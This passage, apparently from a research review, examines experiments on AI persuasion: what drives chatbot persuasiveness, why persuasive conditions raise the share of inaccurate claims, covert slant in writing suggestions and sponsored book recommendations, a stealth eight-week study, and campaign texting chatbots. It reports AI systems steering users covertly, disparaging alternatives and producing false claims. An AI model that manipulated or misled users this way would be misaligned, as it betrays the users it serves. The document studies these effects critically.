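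The size of the experiments may explain some of the disagreement. Small experiments can reliably detect only large effects, so those that find a clear effect tend to overestimate it. The studies also make different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues compared their personalized model with human debaters, so their result combines the benefit of personal details with the benefit of using AI.

Another possible reason is that a conversation already provides personal information. Someone writing a fixed message knows nothing about the reader without a profile, so the profile may help a lot. In the 19-model study, even the models without personal data could respond to what the participant said. The woman's age and party may add little once a model has read about the mother and the clinic. Personality traits may also be more useful than the mostly demographic and political details that Hackenburg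 and colleagues supplied.

Personalization can help only if different people respond to different arguments. If a figure showing that pollution fell in another city is the best argument for nearly everyone, tailoring the argument to the reader adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that people differ less in this way than advocates of targeting assume.

### Instructions

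The instructions a model received affected its persuasiveness more than personal data did. In each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The table shows the effects of the other seven relative to the basic set, and the average number of fact-checkable claims.

| Instructions | What the model should do | All experiments (points) | Third experiment (points) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
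|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in Parliament | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | – | 4.3 |
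| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own moral values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

With the information instructions, the total effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic ones, an increase of 27%.

Deep canvassing did worst, although human canvassers have used it to change attitudes on doorsteps. Argyle and colleagues found that motivational interviewing was often the weakest of their four approaches. In it, the model asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change and offered no new information. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that listening may work less well when a machine does it, because people see AI as less empathetic. These results are therefore little evidence of how well the techniques work when people use them.

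### Counting claims

The most effective instructions also led models to state the most facts. Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation, across all the conversations. In the argument about the city centre, a figure for how far pollution fell elsewhere would count as a claim, but "everyone deserves clean air" would not.

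GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages written by the persuading models. A version of GPT-4o with web search then looked up each claim and scored its accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers did the same work for 198 messages, all written by an earlier version of GPT-4o. Their claim counts correlated with the software's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84.

Across the eight sets of instructions the team compared, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The team estimates that the density of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in effect between all its experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. Each condition is a particular combination of model, training, instructions and personal data, so the 44% does not measure differences between individual participants.

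This is good evidence that density matters, but it does not prove that adding claims causes the whole gain. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and instructions to give evidence may change a reply in other ways. In the third experiment, the norms instructions produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic instructions but slightly less persuasion. A claim about how many people support a policy can be checked, but it may give the listener no reason to support the policy.

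Additional claims also seem to have less effect as they accumulate. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o in the first experiment, the information instructions added about six claims and 2.7 points, or roughly 0.4 points per claim. In the third experiment, which included newer models, they added about 17 claims and 2.8 points, or 0.16 points per claim.

The density of claims explains little of the reward model's gain in persuasion. On the open models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The reward model must have been selecting replies largely for something else, perhaps for which facts they contained or how well they answered the last objection.

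### The cost in accuracy

Most of the models' claims were accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 out of 100. Among the open models given the same post-training, larger ones were more accurate. But the conditions that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

With the information instructions, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, so the average number of false claims rose from about two to nine or ten. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.

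Newer models were not necessarily more accurate. The March 2025 GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its accuracy rate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, roughly the same share as for the small Llama. GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older than GPT-4.5, was about 13 percentage points more accurate.

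Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the false claims caused the additional persuasion or only accompanied it. They told Llama 405B to use made-up information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information instructions. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, while persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Across the experiments, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

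Both results suggest that the false claims were a by-product. A model that has to supply many facts may run out of facts it can reproduce correctly and generate plausible substitutes. The Llama test is weak evidence, however, because the instruction to fabricate barely changed how much the model fabricated. The comparison across conditions is stronger evidence, but the researchers did not randomly assign the number of false claims.

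The answer may also depend on the subject. In the conspiracy experiments from the previous section, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its success at promoting conspiracy theories by almost two thirds. Many policy questions have true arguments on both sides, so a persuader can do well without lying, but someone arguing for a false conspiracy theory has far less true evidence to use.

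A conversation containing 25 claims is hard to treat as ordinary rational persuasion, even when every claim is true. The average conversation lasts nine minutes, so the participant would encounter a new claim about every 20 seconds and have no time to check it.

### Combining the methods

To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a program to predict how persuasive each combination of model, training, instructions and personal data would be. They selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how much those participants' views had changed. The program made each prediction without using data from that conversation, so the researchers weren't simply picking conversations that happened to go well.

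The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who had disagreed with the model's position at the start, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in each of those conversations, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims overall, 16% of them inaccurate. That amounts to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from an overall average of about one.

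The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which has the same title as the final article, gives slightly different figures from it. The preprint reports an effect of 26.5 points among initial opponents and 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The differences do not affect the conclusions. The final article still describes the effect on opponents as 74.3% above average, which matches the preprint's 26.5 points rather than the article's 26.1.

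### Newer models and campaign advertising

The study in *Science* covered models released up to the spring of 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven other models, most of them newer, and compared them with political advertising, which the *Science* study did not do. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American issues: whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

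They measured the share of people who took the model's side after the conversation and compared it with the share among people who had watched an unrelated video or seen a blank page. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with points on a 0–100 attitude scale.

In August 2025, chatbots arguing for lower tuition fees raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a 30- to 60-second video of a person making the case raised it by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage moved opinion 13.6 points toward their side. A technical fault had replaced the video on that issue with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used the video's effect from an earlier experiment, which was 5.9 points after they adjusted for differences between the participants.

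The chatbots had more time to persuade people than the short videos did. The median conversation had seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone can say in a minute. The experiment shows that a conversation with these models persuades more than a short video, but not that AI would be more persuasive with a message of equal length.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model on both issues in August. A second experiment in November tested four models, which now always argued against the participant's existing view. Each received either plain instructions to persuade or the exact information instructions from the 19-model study.

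| Model, November 2025 | Overall effect (percentage points) | Plain instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These averages are uncertain by several points because the effects varied widely between issues and between sides. The ranking is clearer on the minimum wage, where Claude (16.7 points) was well ahead of Grok (10.7). Claude's lead over GPT-5 (14.5) could be due to chance. When the models argued against a policy, GPT-5 and Claude were equally persuasive.

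Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. An earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 in a similar setting supports this, because it found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But their own experiments cannot show that persuasiveness rose from August to November, because the task and the participants changed. Grok 4 also came last in November, although its developer had reported strong results on tests of knowledge and reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that commercial models of similar ability can differ a lot in persuasiveness.

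The information instructions gave no overall advantage in either experiment. They seemed to help Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect, and in August they had also reduced GPT-4.1's. Instructions that worked best across one generation of models can therefore make particular models in the next generation less persuasive.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare small batches of conversations and suggest why some models were more persuasive. They merged its suggestions into ten strategies and had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for each strategy on a scale from 1 to 5. A research assistant also rated 100 of the conversations, and those ratings correlated positively with GPT-5.2's on all ten strategies.

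Conversations with more calls to action, such as suggestions to sign a petition or ring a state representative, were associated with larger changes of opinion. Each additional point in the rating for calls to action corresponded to about 0.38 points on a five-point attitude scale. Rebutting the participant was associated with smaller changes (−0.33), as was hedging (−0.12). Citing sources and numbers was almost unrelated to opinion change (0.01). GPT-5 used calls to action unusually often under the plain instructions, which may partly explain why it was so persuasive under those instructions.

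A model may suggest signing a petition because the participant has already changed their mind, and it has more opportunities to rebut someone who keeps objecting. In both cases, whether the participant's opinion changed would affect the model's strategy, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a petition link changes minds.

It is therefore unclear whether information density still predicts persuasion in newer models. Chen and colleagues rated how prominently a model cited evidence but did not count its claims, and a reply can contain many claims without naming a source. The newer models may also have given enough facts under plain instructions that adding more made little difference, especially on an issue as familiar as the minimum wage. In the contests with debaters, which included models from 2026, persuaders who made more claims still tended to persuade more. An experiment that randomly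 varied the number of claims while keeping length and tone the same would test this better than either study did.

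## Persuasion hidden in ordinary assistance

In most of the experiments described so far, a model argued for one side of a disputed question. People usually use chatbots for more ordinary tasks, such as summarizing a text, writing a letter or choosing what to buy, and this help can change their views even when it contains no argument.

Suppose a resident wants to write to her council about closing the city centre to cars. If she asks an assistant for background, it has to pick a few facts out of hundreds, and it may mention the cleaner air but not the shops that lost customers. When she types "I am writing because", it may suggest "I want my children to breathe clean air". If she asks which bicycle to buy, it may describe one warmly and cover another in one flat sentence. Everything it writes could be true, so she would notice the influence only if she knew what a different assistant would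 have offered her.

### Where the slant comes from

The company that runs the assistant, its operator, can deliberately slant the assistant's answers through instructions in the system prompt. Those instructions don't have to include persuasion tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use.

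A model can also pick up a slant from its training text or from the people who rated its replies. In 2024 the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right British think tank, reported that 23 of 24 AI systems showed a left-leaning bias in their answers to policy questions, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. The finding does not show that these answers moved any readers to the left.

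An operator can change an assistant's slant overnight or give different customers different slants. A slant from training can appear in every product built on the model, and the companies selling those products may not know about it.

An instruction can have a much larger effect on people's views than a model's own leanings. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people discussed a political subject with a model that either responded naturally or was instructed to argue for a side. The instructions raised the share of people who took that side by 10.6 percentage points. But a slant from training could still matter more overall if it reaches far more people than any one operator's instructions do.

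### Suggested sentences

Email programs and word processors now offer to finish users' sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether such suggestions can change opinions. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant's slant affected both what these people wrote, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

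Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the authors, then worked with a larger team on a study of about 2,500 people, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Participants wrote about political subjects, and the researchers made the AI lean left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. UNN reports that participants' views moved towards the AI's position whether it leaned left or right, so the result does not depend on one side having the better arguments.

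The shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. That is an eighth of the scale, or about 12 points out of 100. It would put the suggestions in the same range as the openly persuasive conversations in the previous two sections, though the studies differ in their subjects and participants.

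UNN reports that the suggestions also changed views more than similar suggestions shown as static text, so new information alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, offers a likely reason. Writers with an assistant spend more of their time evaluating the AI's ideas and building on them, instead of searching their memories for something to say. The resident who sees the suggestion about clean air may start thinking of examples to support it and never remember her mother's trouble reaching the clinic.

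This could happen even if she deletes the suggestion. Particle.news reports that views shifted among people who did not accept the AI's text, which suggests that people were not simply changing their opinions to match what they had just written. A record of which suggestions a person accepted would therefore miss some of the influence.

Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their views. Naaman called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in attitudes. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped people resist a model in an open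 conversation.

The difference may arise because a warning is easier to act on when the persuasion is open. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a policy can discount its arguments, but someone who knows that her writing assistant is biased still has to work out which of the thoughts in her letter she would have had without it. If she is warned only afterwards, she will also have developed her own reasons for the view.

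The researchers chose the slant in both studies, so the results show what an operator could do. They also suggest how people might respond to a slant that comes from training, though an ordinary assistant's suggestions may be much less one-sided.

### Sponsored books

A seller has a motive to slant an assistant's advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how well such slanting works by asking 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, which they expected to receive. A computer randomly chose one in five of the books they saw to be sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

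Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of the chatbot's four versions showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
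|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

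Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot raised the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points, so about one in three participants chose a sponsored book because of how the chatbot talked about the books. The five models did not differ reliably in how well they persuaded.

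Of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot, 22.3% reported noticing any bias. They were usually right about the details, since 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. When the chatbot was told to hide its aim, the share who reported bias fell to 14.6%. Hiding the aim also made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still sold sponsored books to about twice as many people as the search page did.

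The chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every conversation and described them in 67 more words, on average, than other books. They attached caveats and warnings to the alternatives or described them briefly and blandly. They rarely made things up. For example, a model could tell a reader who wants a thriller that the sponsored book is impossible to put down and that its rival "may feel slow to some readers", and both statements might be defensible.

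Making the unsponsored books less appealing seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored ones. Salvi and colleagues found that caveats about unsponsored books most strongly predicted that a reader would choose a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of the unsponsored books. Tailoring the recommendation to the reader came third. But the models chose these tactics in response to each conversation, so some of the association may be due to reverse causation, as with the calls to action in the previous section.

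The label and warning lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that labels do nothing, because the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points and participants were not randomly assigned to see labels. The team ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants. Still, more than half of the people who saw the labels chose a sponsored book, which suggests that a label on a product does little to help a shopper judge the advice around it.

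After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. The result could equally mean that most people cared little which book they got, since more than 60% gave up a book with an average price of $7.40 for a dollar. Weak preferences are easy to change, so the same chatbot might have much less success influencing someone's choice of laptop or pension.

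The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Some people evidently resented the steering, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

### Influence that nobody ordered

An assistant can change people's minds even without instructions to persuade, and some of these changes may be welcome. For example, a person who changes her opinion of a tax after learning how it works has not obviously been harmed. Researchers need a standard for judging such changes that does not depend on which side they favour.

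*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again. The change in their average opinion indicates how the public's views might change if people had time to study the issues.

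The team used 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as voting reform, energy and taxes. They asked 4,088 Americans to rate some of the proposals, then randomly assigned three quarters of the participants to discuss them with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The other participants talked to a model about travel. The researchers encouraged people to treat the model as a discussion partner and did not tell the model to argue for a side.

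About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for the political proposals and 1.30 points for proposals about AI. These averages count movement in either direction, including the small changes people make whenever they answer a question twice, so they are not comparable with the persuasive effects in earlier sections.

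The proposals that gained support after conversations with the models tended to be those that had gained support in the deliberative polls. The people who talked about travel showed no such pattern, which suggests that discussing the policies caused it. The six models had similar effects, although participants enjoyed some far more than others and gave GPT-5 relatively low ratings.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that the models inform people well. As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, two processes can move average opinion in the same direction for different reasons. Half of the 12 topics also concerned how chatbots should behave, and a chatbot is not a neutral source on that subject. And because the agreement is between averages across many proposals, a model could mislead people about one of them without noticeably changing the overall pattern.

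Deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but talking to a model left it about the same. People's opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though the increase was not reliably larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may tell people what they want to hear, which training on users' approval can encourage, while a stranger at a deliberative poll is freer to disagree.

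### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

A ten-minute study cannot show how using a slanted assistant for months affects people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

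The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation was about as effective as the chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested on tuition fees, so unusually stubborn participants or fixed views on the policy cannot explain the small effect of the hidden persuasion.

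The hidden effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's original views would make the estimate more precise, but even without that adjustment, the upper end of the range is about 0.12, only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

There are two ways to explain such a small effect. The subject may rarely have come up, or the hidden arguments may have failed to persuade people who encountered them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier paper by Kalla and colleagues, makes the same distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. The average effect on a whole group combines the two:

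average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

The hidden arguments had an average effect of 0.034 across the group, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. If they reached everyone, they were about a tenth as effective as the open conversation. If they reached half the group, their effect on those people was about 0.07, or a fifth of the open conversation's. If they reached only about 9% (0.034 ÷ 0.36), they were as effective as the open conversation.

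Kalla's abstract does not report how often the policy came up, so it does not settle which explanation is right. He emphasises exposure, arguing that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is plausible, since people who want help with a recipe or a spreadsheet have little reason to mention economic policy. But a hidden argument may also be weaker because it has to fit into an answer about something else. Timing may have contributed too, because the open conversation came after the eight weeks and its effect probably had less time to fade than that of an argument from the first week.

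Exposure could also explain why the studies of writing and shopping found such large effects. Everyone who wrote about the death penalty saw suggestions on it, and everyone who asked for a book saw a sponsored one. If exposure is the main constraint, a slanted assistant will influence people most on the subjects they bring to it, such as what to buy, and much less on policies they seldom ask about.

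Kalla's design offers a way to check this. Among people who raised the subject, researchers could compare those who had the biased chatbot with those who had the ordinary one. This would be fairer than comparing everyone whose chatbot mentioned the policy with everyone else, because people who bring up economic policy probably differ from those who don't. If both chatbots behaved the same way until the policy first came up, the biased-chatbot and ordinary-chatbot groups should have been alike until then. A large difference between them would suggest weak exposure, and a small one would suggest weak influence.

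## From experimental effects to real-world influence

In the election experiments, researchers recruited people to talk to a chatbot. A campaign has to find voters who will do it unprompted, and it gains only if the people who change their minds still think the same when they vote. Multiplying the steps together shows how many people are left at the end:

lasting changes = people contacted × share who converse × share who switch × share of the effect that lasts

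The last three factors are fractions, so a very small value for any of them keeps the total small. For example, if only one in 100 recipients replied to a chatbot, it would win over just one recipient in 200 even if it persuaded half of those who replied.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Several companies sold American campaigns AI agents that hold conversations by text message. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) explains that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One supplier, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026, but by July it had about half that number. The companies say their clients dislike publicity, so the total number of campaigns using such agents is unknown.

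According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign typically gives the supplier its speeches, press releases and website text, and the agent draws on that material instead of the open web. Convos' system scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). Staff can read the conversations and decide whom to contact again.

Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trains its agents in deep canvassing, the listening-based approach that did worst in the 19-model study. A campaign may still want to use it to learn about voters. One woman texted with a Vector agent for more than half an hour and told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never told anyone.

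### From 23,000 texts to about five voters

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in West Virginia, told CBS News that his campaign had sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 recipients had a conversation with the agent. In the American presidential experiment, the chatbots won over roughly 1 in 25 of the people who had not planned to vote for their candidate, and about a third of the effect on attitudes lasted a month. Applying both rates to Parsi's campaign gives:

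| Step | Rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Received a text | – | 23,000 |
| Had a conversation | 1.7% | 400 |
| Switched their vote | 1 in 25 | 16 |
| Still switched a month later | 1 in 3 | 5 |

The campaign can count the texts it sent, but it cannot tell how many people read them.

Campaigns and the companies that sell the service report the reply rates, and they don't all count the same thing. Vector's figures of over 3 million texts and 35,000 conversations give a rate of about 1.2%. But a partner in the firm told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. On those figures, 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a long exchange. Many of the other replies may be from people asking the campaign to leave them alone.

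The switching rate comes from a randomized experiment, but in a different setting. Nature Asia cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to real politics. The rate also varies between elections. About one in ten participants switched in Canada and Poland, and at that rate Parsi would be left with 13 people instead of five.

How much of the effect lasts until the vote depends on when the conversation takes place. If it is the night before the election, most of the 16 may still hold their new view when they vote. After a conversation in spring, fewer than five may still hold it, since only about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months in the British contests with human persuaders. The calculation also assumes that if a third of the average change in attitude lasts, a third of the switchers will keep their new view, which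 may not be true.

The figure of five people illustrates the method and is not an estimate of the votes Parsi gained, because voters who reply to a text differ from paid participants. Some of these voters already support the candidate, so they have no vote to switch. Others write back to complain, and Parsi says he phoned everyone who expressed concern about the tool. Paid participants also had a reason to finish the conversation, while a voter can stop after one message.

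Other differences could make the texts more persuasive than the experiment. Voters probably know less about a challenger for the House than they knew about Trump or Harris. Vector also says that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, compared with a median of about six minutes in the experiment.

Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of AI texting in the midterms. For a good one, researchers could wait until voters replied, then randomly assign each to an agent that argues for the candidate or one that discusses something neutral, and survey everyone later. If the true immediate effect were 1 in 25, they would need about 2,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. For a lasting effect of 1 in 75, they would need about 22,000 per group. Vector's 35,000 conversations would have been ample for the first test and somewhat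 too few for the second, even if everyone had answered the survey.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

The 2025 preprint *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026) gives the published range as $48 to $75.

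The researchers began with a survey experiment on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The team then paid for real conversations in three ways and divided the cost of each conversation by the lasting effect:

| How the team reached people | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
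|---|---|---|---|
| Ad on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip (estimated) | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports the policy five weeks later because of the message. The team did not measure votes.

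The chatbot's advantage depends on what the team assumed about the ads' effect and price. People watch a video more attentively in an experiment than while waiting for a YouTube clip to start, so the team asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment. Their median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%. With the median, ads would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. The team also used a price of $50 per thousand views, which campaign professionals had suggested. Google's own figures of $2.70 to $8.10 would lower the cost per persuaded voter to between $5 and $16, even with the 1% assumption.

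The researchers did not lower their estimate of the chatbot's effect to account for use outside the experiment. If the chatbot kept only half its effect there, the $74 cost would rise to about $147. A conversation may warrant a smaller reduction than an ad, because a person who types an answer must have paid some attention. But the researchers found that Prolific participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through the Meta ads. The study therefore does not establish that chatbots are cheaper than advertising.

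Reaching enough people is also difficult. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade an estimated 5,500 voters. The researchers estimate that a Meta campaign reaching half of American adults could persuade 57,000, compared with 21,000 for a month of YouTube ads. But they extrapolated the Meta figure from 73 conversations among 8,253 people who saw the ad. A university ran that ad, and people may be less willing to respond to a political campaign.

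In the worked example, Parsi's campaign would have needed to send about 4,300 texts for each lasting switch. To match a cost of $100 per persuaded voter, it could spend at most 2.3 cents per text, including the AI and any staff time.

### Whether voters accept AI outreach

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to think of a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to people like them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

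The table shows how these changes affected average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Threat to personal freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
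| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

People disliked AI outreach but were about as willing to take part in it as in a conversation with a human. Britons were less willing to talk to an AI when the purpose was to persuade, but this was the only one of the four differences in willingness that was statistically clear. British people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the idea of talking to a chatbot. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats, similarly told CBS News that chatbots may reach voters who do not want to talk to an organiser at their door.

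The researchers had expected persuasion by AI to provoke a stronger reaction than the separate effects of AI and persuasion added together. They found no such effect in either country. In Britain, on several measures, the combination was less damaging than the sum of the two effects.

The participants were judging a described encounter, and saying that one would take part is much easier than answering an unexpected text. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about reply rates. They do suggest that a campaign can lose support among people who never reply, which the chain leaves out. In the West Virginia example, about 22,600 people received a text and had no conversation. If the text turned one in 4,500 of them against the candidate, the loss would cancel the five people gained. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not measure votes, so nobody knows whether the real figure is higher or lower.

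### Why attention may keep the effects small

Simon argues that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including for good purposes such as helping people stop smoking.

AI could even make attention scarcer. A Cleveland voter told KERA News that she received up to five political texts a day and found them extremely annoying. Alter said political texting used to work until campaigns overused it. If cheap agents lead more campaigns to send more texts, reply rates may fall, and the 2026 rate of 1.7% could be a poor guide to later elections.

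Campaigns also compete for the same voters. CBS News reports that in policy conversations during the American experiment, chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. If both campaigns' chatbots talked to equal numbers of the other's supporters, most of the effect would cancel out, leaving an average shift across everyone of about 0.85 points towards Harris. Chatbots also compete with other campaigning. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online advertising alone in the 2024 election cycle.

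No one has measured a large effect from AI persuasion outside experiments. The UK AI Security Institute has found little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale, though it warns that this may change. Covert state campaigns have mostly struggled to find an audience. An AI assistant that covertly tried to persuade its users for eight weeks had almost no effect on their political views.

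The falling price of AI does little to reduce the cost of persuading voters. In the Meta experiment, running the model cost about 5 cents out of $3.68 per conversation, so even a free model would have reduced the $74 cost per persuaded voter by only a dollar. More persuasive models would reduce it more. If a newer model had one and a half times the lasting effect, the cost would fall to $49, almost all of it still spent on getting people's attention.

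### Voters who start the conversation

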